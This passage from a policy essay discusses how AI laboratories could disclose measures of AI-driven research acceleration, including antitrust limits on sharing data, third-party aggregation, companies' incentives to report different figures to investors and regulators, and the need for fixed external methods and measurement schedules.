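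At the other extreme, companies could give up secrecy altogether. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses the AI Futures Project's plan for a treaty between the United States and China under which, roughly, anything one AI researcher could see, every other could see too. This would make laboratories far easier to compare, but it requires an agreement between governments that is much more ambitious than a reporting rule.

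Antitrust law is a separate obstacle, because competitors that exchange sensitive information may use it to coordinate. Cotra writes that sharing details privately is "very tough socially and legally", and that attempts at a private programme across laboratories have been very difficult. A third party can reduce the legal risk. Under US antitrust guidance from 1996 to 2023, health care providers could normally share prices and wages safely through a survey if a third party ran it and the data were more than three months old. Each published statistic also had to include data from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it.

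The authorities have withdrawn that guidance, which never covered AI companies, but it shows what they once considered safe. By that standard, four laboratories would be too few. The five developers that METR lists as past partners (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon) would be just enough if none dominated the total. Publishing a figure also usually raises less suspicion than sharing it privately between competitors.

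With so few laboratories, the best compromise is probably to publish each one's overall acceleration by name and keep the underlying records confidential. An assessor could describe the causes broadly, for example by reporting whether extra chips explain more or less than half of the acceleration. Companies already allow some of this, and it would let the public compare laboratories, which pooled totals do not.

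### Reporting high or low

A company has reason to report fast progress to investors and slow progress to a regulator that might restrict it. Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two in its public risk report in August, then warned in its share offering filing in November that it might be about to reach that threshold. The pace may have risen in between, so the two statements don't prove that Anthropic adjusted its message to its audience. But outsiders can't rule that out without a figure calculated the same way both times.

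Requiring companies to give investors and regulators the same figure would remove the easiest way to skew it, but a company could still choose a convenient method. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on one assumption about the difficulty of tasks. If a law set a limit of 2, a company free to choose that assumption could report a figure above or below the limit. Someone outside the company therefore has to fix the index, the baseline and the formula before the results are known, and rerun at least some of the tests.

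Disclosure rules can also discourage measurement. According to PulseAugur, METR acknowledges that such rules may give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks. A company that must publish any estimate of acceleration it makes could stop making them. To prevent this, the rules would have to require measurements on a fixed schedule, with a public note whenever a company misses one.
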